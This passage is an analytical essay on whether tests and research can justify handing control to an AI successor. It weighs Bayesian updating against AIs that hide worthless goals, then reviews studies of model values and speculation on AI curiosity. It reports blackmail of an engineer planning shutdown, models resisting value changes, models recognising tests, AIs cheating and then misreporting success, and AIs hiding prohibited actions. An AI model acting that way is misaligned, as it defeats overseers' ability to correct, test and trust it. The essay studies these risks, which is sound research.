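The probability of good behaviour under this prior is 0.27 + 0.04 + 0.27 = 0.58, so one good result raises g from 0.3 to 0.27/0.58, or about 0.47. A second raises it to about 0.496, and a third to just under 0.5.

No number of independent tests of this kind can raise g above 0.5. Good behaviour lowers the probability of goals that would have caused bad behaviour, and after a few tests these have almost no probability left to lose. Worthwhile goals and look-alikes remain equally probable, because the results were equally likely under both. Handing over control is therefore worth at most 50, and the maxmin choice is to keep control.

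In general, the ceiling is the initial probability of worthwhile goals divided by the combined initial probability of worthwhile goals and look-alikes. The starting value of g matters less than how a prior splits the worthless goals. The last column of the next table gives the likelihood ratio that further evidence would need to exceed to raise g above 0.6. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the AI has worthwhile goals divided by its probability if the AI is a look-alike.

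| Worthwhile | Worthless, shows in tests | Look-alike | g after one good result | Ceiling for g | Ratio to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.75 | none needed |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.1 |

The top three priors all start with g at 0.3, but one good result raises the first above 0.6. The last prior starts at 0.55 and never rises above 0.6. Someone can learn a great deal from ordinary tests if they expect most bad AIs to be obviously bad, but very little if they expect most to be well disguised.

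The same limit applies to contaminated sets. Suppose the reference prior gives 0.9 to worthwhile goals and 0.05 to each kind of worthless goal. After many good results, the worst mixture puts all of ε on look-alikes. With ε at 0.2, testing raises the worst case for handing over only from 72 to 75. With ε at 0.4, testing raises it from 54 to about 56, which is still not enough. The tipping point for ε rises only from one third to about 0.35.

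### Evidence that separates the hypotheses

For the prior in the worked example, only evidence that is more likely if the AI has worthwhile goals than if it is a look-alike can raise g above 0.5. For g to reach 0.6, worthwhile goals must end up at least 1.5 times as probable as look-alikes, so the total likelihood ratio must exceed 1.5.

Even a poor detector could meet that figure. Suppose a method of inspecting an AI's internal workings clears 90 per cent of systems with worthwhile goals and 45 per cent of look-alikes. It misses almost half of the look-alikes, but the ratio is 2, so a system that passed it after many ordinary tests would have a g of about two thirds. Handing over would then be worth 67 under this prior.

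Weaker methods can be enough when combined. If each has a ratio of 1.2, two together give 1.44, which is slightly too low, and three give about 1.73, which raises g to 0.63. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the methods fail independently. If all three test for the same sign of deception, a look-alike that lacks the sign will pass all three, and the combined ratio may be barely above 1.2.

The ratio is hard to know because researchers need look-alikes whose real goals they already know to measure how often look-alikes pass. They can build such systems on purpose, but the ones that training produces by accident might be harder to catch. Anyone unsure of the ratio has to treat it as another range, and maxmin uses the lowest value in that range.

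### Discarding priors that fit badly

Updating keeps every prior that gave the evidence some probability, even one that made it look like a near miracle. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, allow people to drop such priors. A prior P survives if

P(data) ≥ k × (the highest probability that any prior in the set gave the data)

where k is a cut-off between 0 and 1. With k at 1, only the priors that fit best survive. With k close to 0, nearly all of them do. In the full version people apply the test to theories, each of which combines a prior with an account of how the data arose.

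Suppose k is 0.1 and three committee members are each certain of a different hypothesis from the worked example. The member who expected openly bad behaviour gave one good result a probability of 0.1, while the other two gave it 0.9. The ratio is 0.11, just above k, so this member stays in the set. After a second good result the ratio falls to about 0.01 and the member is removed. Bayes' theorem alone could never have ruled this member out, because the member's g started at 0 and would have stayed there whatever the data.

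The member who is certain that the AI is a look-alike also has a g of 0, but gave the results exactly the same probability as the member who expected worthwhile goals. This member therefore survives any number of tests, even with k at its strictest value of 1, so the worst case for handing over is still 0. The more moderate prior from the worked example also survives a cut-off of 0.1, since it gives any run of good results at least 60 per cent of the best available probability.

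The rule can even work against an AI with worthwhile goals. A look-alike that is trying to pass tests might behave better in them than a sincere system that sometimes makes mistakes. If the look-alike behaves well 95 per cent of the time and the sincere system 90 per cent, and k is 0.1, a run of 43 good results is enough to discard the prior that assigns probability 1 to worthwhile goals.

Discarded priors can also return, because people rerun the comparison each time they get new data. Suppose the AI behaves badly in a third test after two good results. The member who expected open misbehaviour gave this sequence a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.009, against 0.081 for each of the others. The ratio is back to 0.11, so this member rejoins the committee.

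Some ambiguity can remain however much data people collect. Epstein and Schneider describe a series of urns, each with five balls. A coin toss at the start settles the colour of one ball, which is the same in every urn. A new administrator chooses the other four for each urn and must include at least one black and one white. Enough draws may reveal the colour of the fixed ball, but not what the next administrator will choose. Even someone who knows the fixed ball is black can say only that the next draw has a 40 to 80 per cent chance of being black.

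An AI's goals may be like the fixed ball, and its circumstances like the other four. Tests might establish much about the goals but still leave it unclear what they would lead to once the AI controlled the future, because that situation would be like a new urn.

Heyen (2014) objects that dropping priors after the fact can make people who dislike unclear odds choose them. Suppose a coin toss decides whether one urn of 100 balls contains 30 black balls or 70. A second urn contains between 30 and 70, and nobody knows how its makers chose the number. Someone draws a black ball from each urn and puts it back. For the first urn, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.58 that the next ball will be black, so a $100 bet on black is worth $58. For the second, a cut-off of 0.9 discards every prior that gave black a probability below 0.63, so the same bet is worth at least $63. The person now prefers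 the second urn because the rule has discarded the priors that made them cautious. A strict cut-off could make people overconfident about a successor in the same way after a few good results.

Vallinder considers a simpler rule that drops any prior that gave a new piece of evidence less than some fixed probability. He objects that the order of the evidence can then affect which priors survive, and that the set might become empty. Epstein and Schneider's rule avoids both problems because it is applied to all the evidence at once and the best-fitting prior always passes. His remaining objection, that discarding priors goes beyond the evidence, applies to their rule too. But it is hard to escape belief inertia without some such step.

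### Whether look-alikes are too contrived to count

If behaviour cannot count against look-alikes, people might exclude them on other grounds. The most tempting is that the hypothesis seems designed to be irrefutable. The idea that bread will nourish people until 2090 and poison them afterwards also fits every meal anyone has eaten, but nobody plans for it. A credal set that had to include every such hypothesis would make prediction impossible.

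Some look-alikes deserve the same treatment. One is the hypothesis that an AI sincerely wants people to flourish until a particular date in 2090 and wants only paperclips after that. This hypothesis fits the AI's perfect record only because someone added the date by hand. A reasonable person can give it next to no weight unless there is a reason to expect training to produce such a date.

Other look-alikes need no such addition. An AI that wants to make paperclips, and understands that people will retrain it if they find out, has a reason to behave well in tests. An embezzler has the same kind of reason to look honest, which is why companies audit their accounts, and nobody considers embezzlement a contrived hypothesis. An AI can also be a look-alike without intending to deceive. The CoinRun agent looked like a coin-collector throughout its training, but it had learned to run right, a goal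 that was, if anything, simpler than the intended one.

It is better to judge a hypothesis by whether it would predict good behaviour even if nobody had adjusted it to fit than by how suspicious it sounds. The "paperclips from 2090" hypothesis fails this test. The patient paperclip-maker hypothesis passes, as does the hypothesis that an AI has strange goals it happens to satisfy by being helpful, at least while helpfulness is the easiest way to achieve them.

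Removing the contrived cases may still change the decision. In the worked example, worthwhile goals and look-alikes both start at 0.3, and testing could lift g above 0.6 only if look-alikes started below 0.2. So a supporter of the handover would have to show that more than a third of the look-alikes' weight belonged to hypotheses like the one about 2090. Under the prior that starts look-alikes at 0.6, the share would have to exceed two thirds.

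People who took the look-alike hypothesis seriously probably never put much weight on arbitrary dates. They worried about deception and about accidental goals like running to the right, and calling the hypothesis contrived doesn't address those worries. Evidence about how training forms goals could help more, because it might show that look-alikes of these kinds are rare before anyone runs a test. If that evidence justified every reasonable person in thinking worthwhile goals more than one and a half times as likely as look-alikes, ordinary good behaviour could provide the remaining evidence needed.

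## What the values of language models show

Language models are the closest thing to a successor that anyone can experiment on. If their goals were reliably decent, that might justify ruling out some of the low priors on a successor having worthwhile goals. But a model that talks about fairness may have learned only to talk that way, and its answers might match those of a model with worthwhile goals. A successor's goals might also differ from those of today's models after much more reinforcement learning, changes it made to itself, or years of competition with other AIs.

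### Coherent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's preferences are consistent with one another or unrelated. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of these outcomes, and presented each pair in both orders in case the order affected the answer.

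From these choices they estimated an average utility μ and a spread σ for each outcome. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility 1 higher than y and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better and had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had cycles in less than 1 per cent.

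The larger models also agreed with each other more, even when they came from different developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train on much of the same text. Whatever the cause, the agreement is hard to reconcile with the idea that training picks a goal at random from all possible goals. If two models' utilities for 500 outcomes were unrelated, the correlation between them would usually fall within about 0.09 of zero.

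The preferences of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that the model's own wellbeing mattered more than a middle-class American's. Presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted either result, so this is some evidence that training produces unintended values. It is much weaker evidence that those values are worthless, because a future that favoured Japanese people over Americans would be unjust but could still be full of people whose lives went well. The preference between nationalities looks like a distorted human value, which is roughly what supporters of the inheritance argument would expect. The model's preference for its own wellbeing is harder to classify, because its worth depends on whether the model has any wellbeing.

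All of this assumes that the preferences belong to the model. In the same paper, Mazeika and colleagues had a language model simulate the preferences of more than 30 politicians and political groups, and used the answers to map political views. Since a model can evidently produce someone else's preferences on request, the preferences it expresses as a helpful assistant could also belong to a role it is playing.

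A linear probe, a simple formula applied to a network's internal activity, could predict a model's utilities, and did so more accurately in larger models. This makes it less likely that the rankings exist only in the models' answers. But a model imitating a senator would presumably need an internal record of what the senator likes. A model that only imitated a decent assistant would need a similar record of what such an assistant likes, so this kind of probe could not distinguish it from a model that actually had those values.

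### Preferences that change with the task

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of this work but varied the context. Five models compared 50 outcomes, sometimes with no context and sometimes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Each model made 122,500 choices.

Each model ranked outcomes in broadly the same order across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between its rankings in two contexts. But on average, 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Trhlik and colleagues also compared how much a model valued one outcome relative to another. For the median pair, the highest ratio across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. A model that values one outcome twice as much as another when writing an essay might value it almost five times as much when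 writing a Reddit post.

In the most striking example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values or design above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

Noise does not fully explain these shifts. In a related experiment on which countries models favour, Trhlik and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the context produced a significant change in 37 per cent of comparisons, compared with 10 per cent for rewording the question and 5 per cent for varying the randomness of the model's answers.

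The experiments could not show whether a model's preferences had changed or only its guess about what the user expected. A person can write a eulogy and then a cruel parody without changing their values. If only the guess changed, the model's answers partly reflect the genre, and its final goals, if it has any, remain unmeasured. If the preferences changed, the model may not have settled final goals, and a successor's goals would depend on later events.

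For a decision about a handover, though, the broad order matters more than the exact ratios. A successor could be badly wrong about how many dogs are worth one cat without making the future worthless. The most stable preferences were about world events, including nuclear war and mass extinction. If the stated preferences are sincere, this stability helps the optimist's case more than the 60.8 per cent figure hurts it.

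A study of real conversations gave similar results. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took 700,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from a week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement and used a Claude model to label the values in each reply. Human reviewers agreed with the labels 98.8 per cent of the time.

The result was a list of 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4 per cent of conversations), professionalism (22.9 per cent) and transparency (17.4 per cent). Claude strongly resisted what a user wanted in only 3.0 per cent of conversations, typically when the request was likely to break Anthropic's rules. Many other values depended on the task. For instance, "healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice.

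Huang and colleagues define a value as a consideration that appears to influence a reply, and they make no claim about what the model is like inside. Most of the common values are professional qualities that describe how Claude does its work. An AI that ultimately wanted only to make paperclips would display them too while it waited for a chance to pursue that goal. The study is still evidence against the expectation that worthless goals would show up openly in everyday use. The models it covers are now old, but nothing in it suggests they were constantly steering people towards strange ends.

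### Whether models act on what they say they prefer

If a model really wanted an outcome, we might expect it to work harder to bring it about. Mazeika and colleagues took a small step towards testing this by asking models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time. But naming a painting takes no effort, so this shows only that a model's answers often agree across two kinds of question.

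Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested directly whether models try harder when the outcome is one they prefer. They first estimated seven models' preferences over religions, animal species, countries and policies. The estimates correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used to make them, so the preferences were coherent. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for what they were told was a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would supposedly fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

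Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6, so the preferences made no detectable difference. The models could do better, since their work won 76.8 per cent of the time when the researchers told them that the competition was important and that they must perform well. Their work got worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful, winning only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against work with no sponsor, so the models were not ignoring what the sponsor would fund.

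The natural reading is that these preferences are not goals, and that telling a model to try hard affects its effort much more than the prospect of saving lives it says it values. But a model might not believe the sponsor's offer, or might think it should do its job equally well whoever benefits, as a good surgeon would. An AI that only appeared to have these values would also produce a null result. If it wanted only paperclips, for example, it would not work harder because a sponsor offered to save elephants instead of wasps.

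The experiment therefore gives little evidence either way on whether a model's final goals are worthwhile. It does weaken any argument that infers what a model would do with the future directly from its stated preferences, whether those are alarming, such as GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country, or reassuring.

### Training that spreads

Narrow training sometimes has broad effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

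Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage from narrow training is broad but uneven. They used a model's internal activity on the test questions before this training to partly predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule, but found no strong examples of models that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

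This is further evidence against goals drawn at random, since a model's earlier training influences how later training affects it. It also suggests that good traits tend to occur together in a model, as do bad ones. Good training might therefore spread in the same way. But it took little to spoil the model, and a successor would go through a great deal of training on tasks that nobody chose for their moral effects.

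Anthropic has tested the optimist's hope. Some of its earlier models misbehaved in honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to do something wrong. In one, an AI finds out that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and can use this to blackmail the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time, averaged across three honeypots involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

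The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethical obligations, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A larger set of these examples (85 million tokens, or fragments of words) reduced it to about 1 per cent.

A very different dataset did equally well with only 3 million tokens. In its examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, so the assistant never had to resist a temptation itself. The quality of the advice was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow its constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why), the rate was 19 per cent.

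The model had learned from conversations but also behaved better when acting on its own with software tools, so the training changed more than its phrasing. But it may have learned to play a character. Kutasov and colleagues think the original models blackmailed people largely because they treated the test as a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction often does. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and so did Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently know what a good character values without fully adopting those values.

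The same work describes a model that was almost an accidental look-alike. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on honeypots resembling the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, so the blackmail score alone would have led people to trust it too much. Broader audits caught the difference, so it was not a complete look-alike, but the case shows that a gap between test results and general behaviour can arise without any scheming.

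Passing a honeypot test is weaker evidence of worthwhile goals if models often recognise the test. Suppose a model with worthwhile goals always passes. A model with worthless goals that has passed every earlier test recognises the honeypot 30 per cent of the time and behaves well. When it doesn't recognise the honeypot, it misbehaves half the time. Its probability of passing is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.65, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.65, or about 1.54. This is just above the 1.5 required in the earlier worked example. If the model recognises the honeypot 80 per cent of the time, the ratio is only 1.11.

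### Mixed results on how far it spreads

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit persisted through a later round of reinforcement learning, but that round used tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents. The result is much weaker evidence about what happens when developers spend months rewarding a model for writing software or making money. The researchers write that their methods cannot replace good reinforcement learning, and they do not claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

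OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a more discouraging result from a similar idea. OpenAI trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before the stage that teaches it to reason. The bad documents made the model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the reasoning stage. In more realistic tests of conversation and autonomous work, the model scored about the same whichever documents it was trained on.

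The bad documents did no lasting harm either, which is somewhat reassuring. But if a single later stage of training can erase the influence of a large set of documents, human writing might also have less influence on a successor that goes through many such stages, which would weaken the inheritance argument. OpenAI describes these results as early and thinks other versions of the method might work better.

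Lindsey, writing from inside Anthropic seven months after Kutasov's results, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov's team tried many datasets and the most obvious one worked badly. Their success shows what good training can do, while Lindsey describes what frequently happens. Under maxmin, what good training can do counts for little, because the worst case has to allow for training that turns out badly.

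Fixes for alignment problems can carry over to larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. This is encouraging for problems that researchers can already measure, but the agents would have no score to improve when dealing with a look-alike.

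### From present models to successors

People who know today's models well disagree about how good they are. Evan Hubinger, who defended a version of the counting argument, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current models are "pretty well aligned". He thinks the choice between what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would each want after ideal reflection would be close, and that he would probably pick Claude.

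Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AIs play down problems in their work, and sometimes cheat and then write a report that convinces a reviewer they succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this from training that rewards whatever makes a human approve. But it is also a familiar human vice, and we can't conclude from it that the AIs' final goals are worthless.

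Even Hubinger remains very worried about future systems, and a simple calculation shows why a good opinion of present models may not be enough. Let h be the probability that present models have worthwhile goals, and c the probability that a successor's goals carry over from them. If they do not carry over, suppose the probability of worthwhile goals is 0.37, the worst case in the earlier example. Then

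g = c × h + (1 − c) × 0.37

If h is 0.9, g exceeds 0.6 only when c is above about 0.43. If c is 0.2, g is about 0.48 and keeping control is better. Even if it were certain that present models have worthwhile goals, c would have to be above about 0.37 for g to exceed 0.6. So the argument depends at least as much on continuity as on whether today's models have worthwhile goals.

*Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who calls generalisation "the fundamental challenge of AI alignment". As AIs get smarter, they work with more abstract ideas and in settings less like those they trained in. The values they learned may then fail to apply as intended, including to decisions no model has been trained on, such as what to do with a galaxy.

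The values of language models are also getting harder to check from their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also mentions real incidents in which AI systems attacked outside computers and tried to hide prohibited actions. Evidence from the written reasoning of older models may therefore be a poor guide to newer ones.

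There is less evidence about AIs that change themselves. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes agents that improve their own coding methods while following a short statement of values. On a programming benchmark, agents given a statement about openness scored 571,927 on average, about 12 per cent more than agents given one about conservation. When the researchers rewrote the openness statement as rules, the score fell to 559,659, though the rules were also longer, which might explain part of the drop. Values, and perhaps their wording, can therefore affect what a self-improving system builds. But the researchers supplied these values in writing, so the experiment does not show whether an agent would keep values from its training after rewriting itself many times.

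Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models expressed more opposition to having their values changed in future. If they acted on this, they would try to preserve their values as they improved themselves, like Gandhi refusing the pill, which would raise c. Preserving them would be good if the values were worthwhile and very bad if they were not.

Competition could lower c. If many AIs compete for resources, those that put more effort into gaining power and copying themselves may come to outnumber those that care about other things, even if all of them started out decent. Mazeika and colleagues found that models moderately favoured spreading AIs similar to themselves, with some scoring above 50 per cent on this measure, and that larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by force. Both findings come from models' answers to questions, but competition would act on their behaviour.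 A model that said it disliked force but used it when losing would do better than one that disliked force and didn't use it.

### Which pessimistic priors survive

The evidence affects some reasons for a low g much more than others.

| Reason for a low g | What it predicts for present models | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Training draws goals at random | Different models have unrelated preferences | Counts against it: Mazeika and colleagues found growing agreement |
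| Worthless goals show openly | Bizarre or hostile aims in everyday use | Counts against it: Huang and colleagues found mostly ordinary service values |
| Good training never reaches new situations | No improvement in tests unlike the training | Refuted by Kutasov and colleagues |
| Models have no settled goals, and later training will supply them | Preferences shift with context and do not motivate | Some support from Trhlik and colleagues and Zhou and Ackerman |
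| Present goals are good, but successors will lose them | Good behaviour now | Little evidence either way |
| Look-alike | Good behaviour in present tests | Little evidence either way |

Anyone who was pessimistic because they pictured an AI's goal as a random point in a vast space should now be less pessimistic. If such a goal affected a model's answers at all, we would not expect models from rival companies to agree so much about parrots, money and nuclear war. To keep the random goal, one has to suppose that it doesn't influence what the model says, which makes it a look-alike. It is legitimate to suppose this, but one can then no longer claim that random goals explain anything we observe.

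The results also make it reasonable to lower w, the probability that an unintended goal is worthless, for a system much like today's. The unintended values that researchers have found so far, such as favouring some nationalities, flattering users and exaggerating results, don't resemble a wish for paperclips. If w is below the earlier limit of about 0.57, handing over is the better choice in the worst case, and I think someone could defend a value that low for a slightly improved version of a current model.

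It is much harder to defend for a successor that has changed a great deal. The pessimistic prior that is hardest to refute may be that present models have no settled final goals. It does not require deception or a strange coincidence, and it fits the findings that a model's preferences change with context and fail to motivate it. On this view, asking whether Claude has worthwhile final goals is like asking what career a baby has chosen. The answer will depend on later training, and the good behavior of present models does not settle it.

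### Evidence that would tell more

Better measurements of models' internals could help most with look-alikes. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, using what it calls natural language autoencoders. According to the research roundup *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, these autoencoders are already useful for suggesting hypotheses in audits, provided researchers check the hypotheses by other means. Those checks are essential because a fluent description of a model's thoughts could still be wrong.

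To identify a final goal, researchers would also have to distinguish a model's own goals from those it has learned its character is supposed to have. They could alter the internal feature that seems to represent a goal and check whether the model's behavior changes in unrelated tasks. An apparent concern for people would look much more like a goal if weakening it changed how the model negotiated, wrote code and planned research. A change only in the model's answers to questions about ethics would suggest that the concern was just a way of speaking.

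A developer could test how much a model's values depend on chance by training it 20 times with different random seeds and comparing the results in unfamiliar situations. Researchers could also train a well-behaved model for a long time to make money in competition with other AIs, with no further safety training, and test its values at regular intervals. Kutasov's result on reinforcement learning would be much more reassuring if it still held after such training.

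Researchers could also make predictions about the next generation of models before anyone trains it. Suppose they publish 20 predictions about how a new model will act in situations that no earlier model has faced. If values carry over between generations, each prediction has an 80 per cent chance of coming true, and if later training largely replaces them, each has a 50 per cent chance. If 16 of the 20 came true, the likelihood ratio would be

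(0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴) / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 47

in favour of values carrying over, assuming the predictions were independent. A few successes like that, across generations with very different training, would justify a much higher minimum for c. They would do little about look-alikes, which would behave just as predictably.

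## Whether a superintelligence would value curiosity for its own sake

If every sufficiently intelligent agent came to value curiosity, it would matter much less whether a successor's goals carried over from present models. Even a successor that began with a strange goal would keep exploring, and might leave a more varied future than one filled with paperclips.

Both sides accept that capable agents explore. An AI that never investigated anything new would plan badly, even if it only wanted paperclips. The two sides disagree about whether an AI would want to find things out when the knowledge served no other goal. As *maximal curiousity is not useful* points out, most people who want the truth want it so they can make useful predictions. However, a child who loves dinosaurs has no such purpose.

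### Why curiosity helps a limited learner

Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when someone does it for its own sake. Singh, Barto and Chentanez argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that what a learner picks up this way is essential for solving practical problems later. For example, a toddler who opens every cupboard in the house gains nothing from it that day, but will know where to look when she needs something.

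Programmers have long tried to give machines something similar. Douglas Lenat's program AM, which looked for new mathematical concepts, used rules of thumb to judge which were interesting. Barto, Singh and Lewis trace the reinforcement learning approach to the early 1990s, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced ways to imitate curiosity with rewards the agent generates itself.

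Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, ask which rewards an agent should have. They separate two things that programmers usually treat as one: the score by which a designer judges the agent, and the reward from which the agent learns. Evolution can take the designer's place, with the number of surviving offspring as the score. The best reward r* is the one that leads to the highest expected score:

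r* = arg max E[ F(h) ], over all r ∈ R

Here R is the set of rewards the designer could choose from, h is the history that results when the agent learns from reward r, and F(h) is the designer's score for that history. Singh and colleagues found that, even in simple problems, many other rewards gave higher scores than the obvious choice, which is F itself.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute the advantage to the agent's limitations. An agent that can plan only one turn ahead might start at the end of a row of rooms, in a room that gives 1 point a turn. The next four rooms give nothing, and the one after them gives 10 points a turn. The agent never leaves the first room, because the next one gives nothing, so it has 100 points after 100 turns. If its designer adds an internal bonus of 2 points for entering any room for the first time, the agent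 walks down the row, reaches the 10-point room on turn 5, and has 960 points after 100 turns, not counting the bonuses.

Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) point out in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that a designer can do better by giving a limited agent a goal the designer does not share. This is the strongest part of the case for convergence, because it explains how an agent could come to value exploration for its own sake even if whoever shaped it wanted exploration as a means to something else.

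But the bonus makes up for the agent's inability to plan the whole trip. An agent that could do so, including the walk back if the fifth room turned out to be empty, would set off without any bonus if it thought the chance of finding the 10 points was more than about 1 per cent. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), a survey, also cautions that the advantages of artificial curiosity are unclear in many situations. A superintelligence would still have limits, since no computer can work out every consequence of every action, but its limits would differ from those of the agent in the first room, and the most useful bonus for it might be very different or zero.

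### Rewards for learning, and boredom

A bonus for anything new has an obvious defect. Static on a television screen is new every second, so an agent with such a bonus might watch it forever. Schmidhuber's later account of curiosity avoids this by rewarding progress in compressing data. An agent that finds a pattern in what it has observed can store the same observations in fewer bits, and its reward is the number of bits saved:

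reward = C_old(h) − C_new(h)

where h is now everything the agent has observed, and C_old(h) and C_new(h) are the lengths of its compressed record before and after it learns something. Suppose it sees 1,000 digits, each 0 or 1, and at first has to store every one. It then notices that they repeat a short pattern, which it can store in 40 bits, and receives a reward of 960. If it looks at the same digits again, it receives nothing, because it has nothing left to learn from them. Static also earns nothing, since there is no pattern to find. The agent looks for things that it does not yet understand but could.

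Some people who are hopeful about AI successors expect boredom to appear in any agent that works well. A language model can get stuck in a loop, because each repetition makes another more likely, so a working agent needs some way to break out, which is boredom in a sense. Successful agents also tend to choose what to learn next. Voyager, an agent that Nvidia researchers built to play the video game Minecraft, continually set itself new tasks. One optimist gives a 90 per cent chance that successors would have a kind of boredom worth having, and the same chance that they would keep actively learning. The chance of both would be 81 per cent if the two were independent, but it is probably higher, because an agent with one would be more likely to have the other.

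These figures are reasonable as estimates of behaviour but too high as estimates of final goals. Developers can prevent loops with a rule that makes recently used words less likely, and the rule works even if the model doesn't dislike repetition. Voyager's designers told it to look for new things. An AI can have a different mechanism that serves the same function as boredom in people, without the side effects that lead bored people to music and travel.

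### Musk's maximally curious AI

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he proposed to build an AI that was "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking", rather than rely on curiosity appearing by itself. According to Fortune (2023), he reasoned that a superintelligence would find humanity more interesting than its absence, since all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together are probably less interesting than people. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

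Musk has kept to this view. In an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson that aired in October 2026, he said that people were unlikely to keep control of an AI vastly more intelligent than they are. In 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese version of the interview, he names truth-seeking and curiosity as the most important principles for making AI safe. He expects a superintelligence to have little interest in ruling people, just as people rarely interfere with chimpanzees in a forest. 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026) reports that he also hopes a curious AI would like to see humans continue to develop and spread to other planets.

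In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander replies to the original proposal that scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI, he argues, might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might decide that simulations were a more efficient way to study people. Or it might learn what it could from happy humans and then move on, like researchers who built a colony of contented rats and later went back to less pleasant experiments.

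Schmidhuber's version of curiosity makes this last possibility more worrying. An agent rewarded for progress in compression gets reward from watching people only while it is still learning about them. Once it has found every pattern it can in human life, it has no more reason to watch people than to look at the 1,000 digits again.

Alexander also doubts that anyone could reliably give an AI the right kind of curiosity. Suppose developers reward an AI for acting curious, and it searches for lost Mayan cities and probes the moons of Neptune. It might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and destroying the solar system would leave it nothing to be unsure about. It might be curious only about things that already exist, and ban people from having children because children would complicate what it is studying. Or it might seek complexity as information theory measures it,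 and replace people with random noise. Rewarding progress in compression would rule out the noise, but developers would still have to make the AI want that progress rather than something that merely accompanied it in training.

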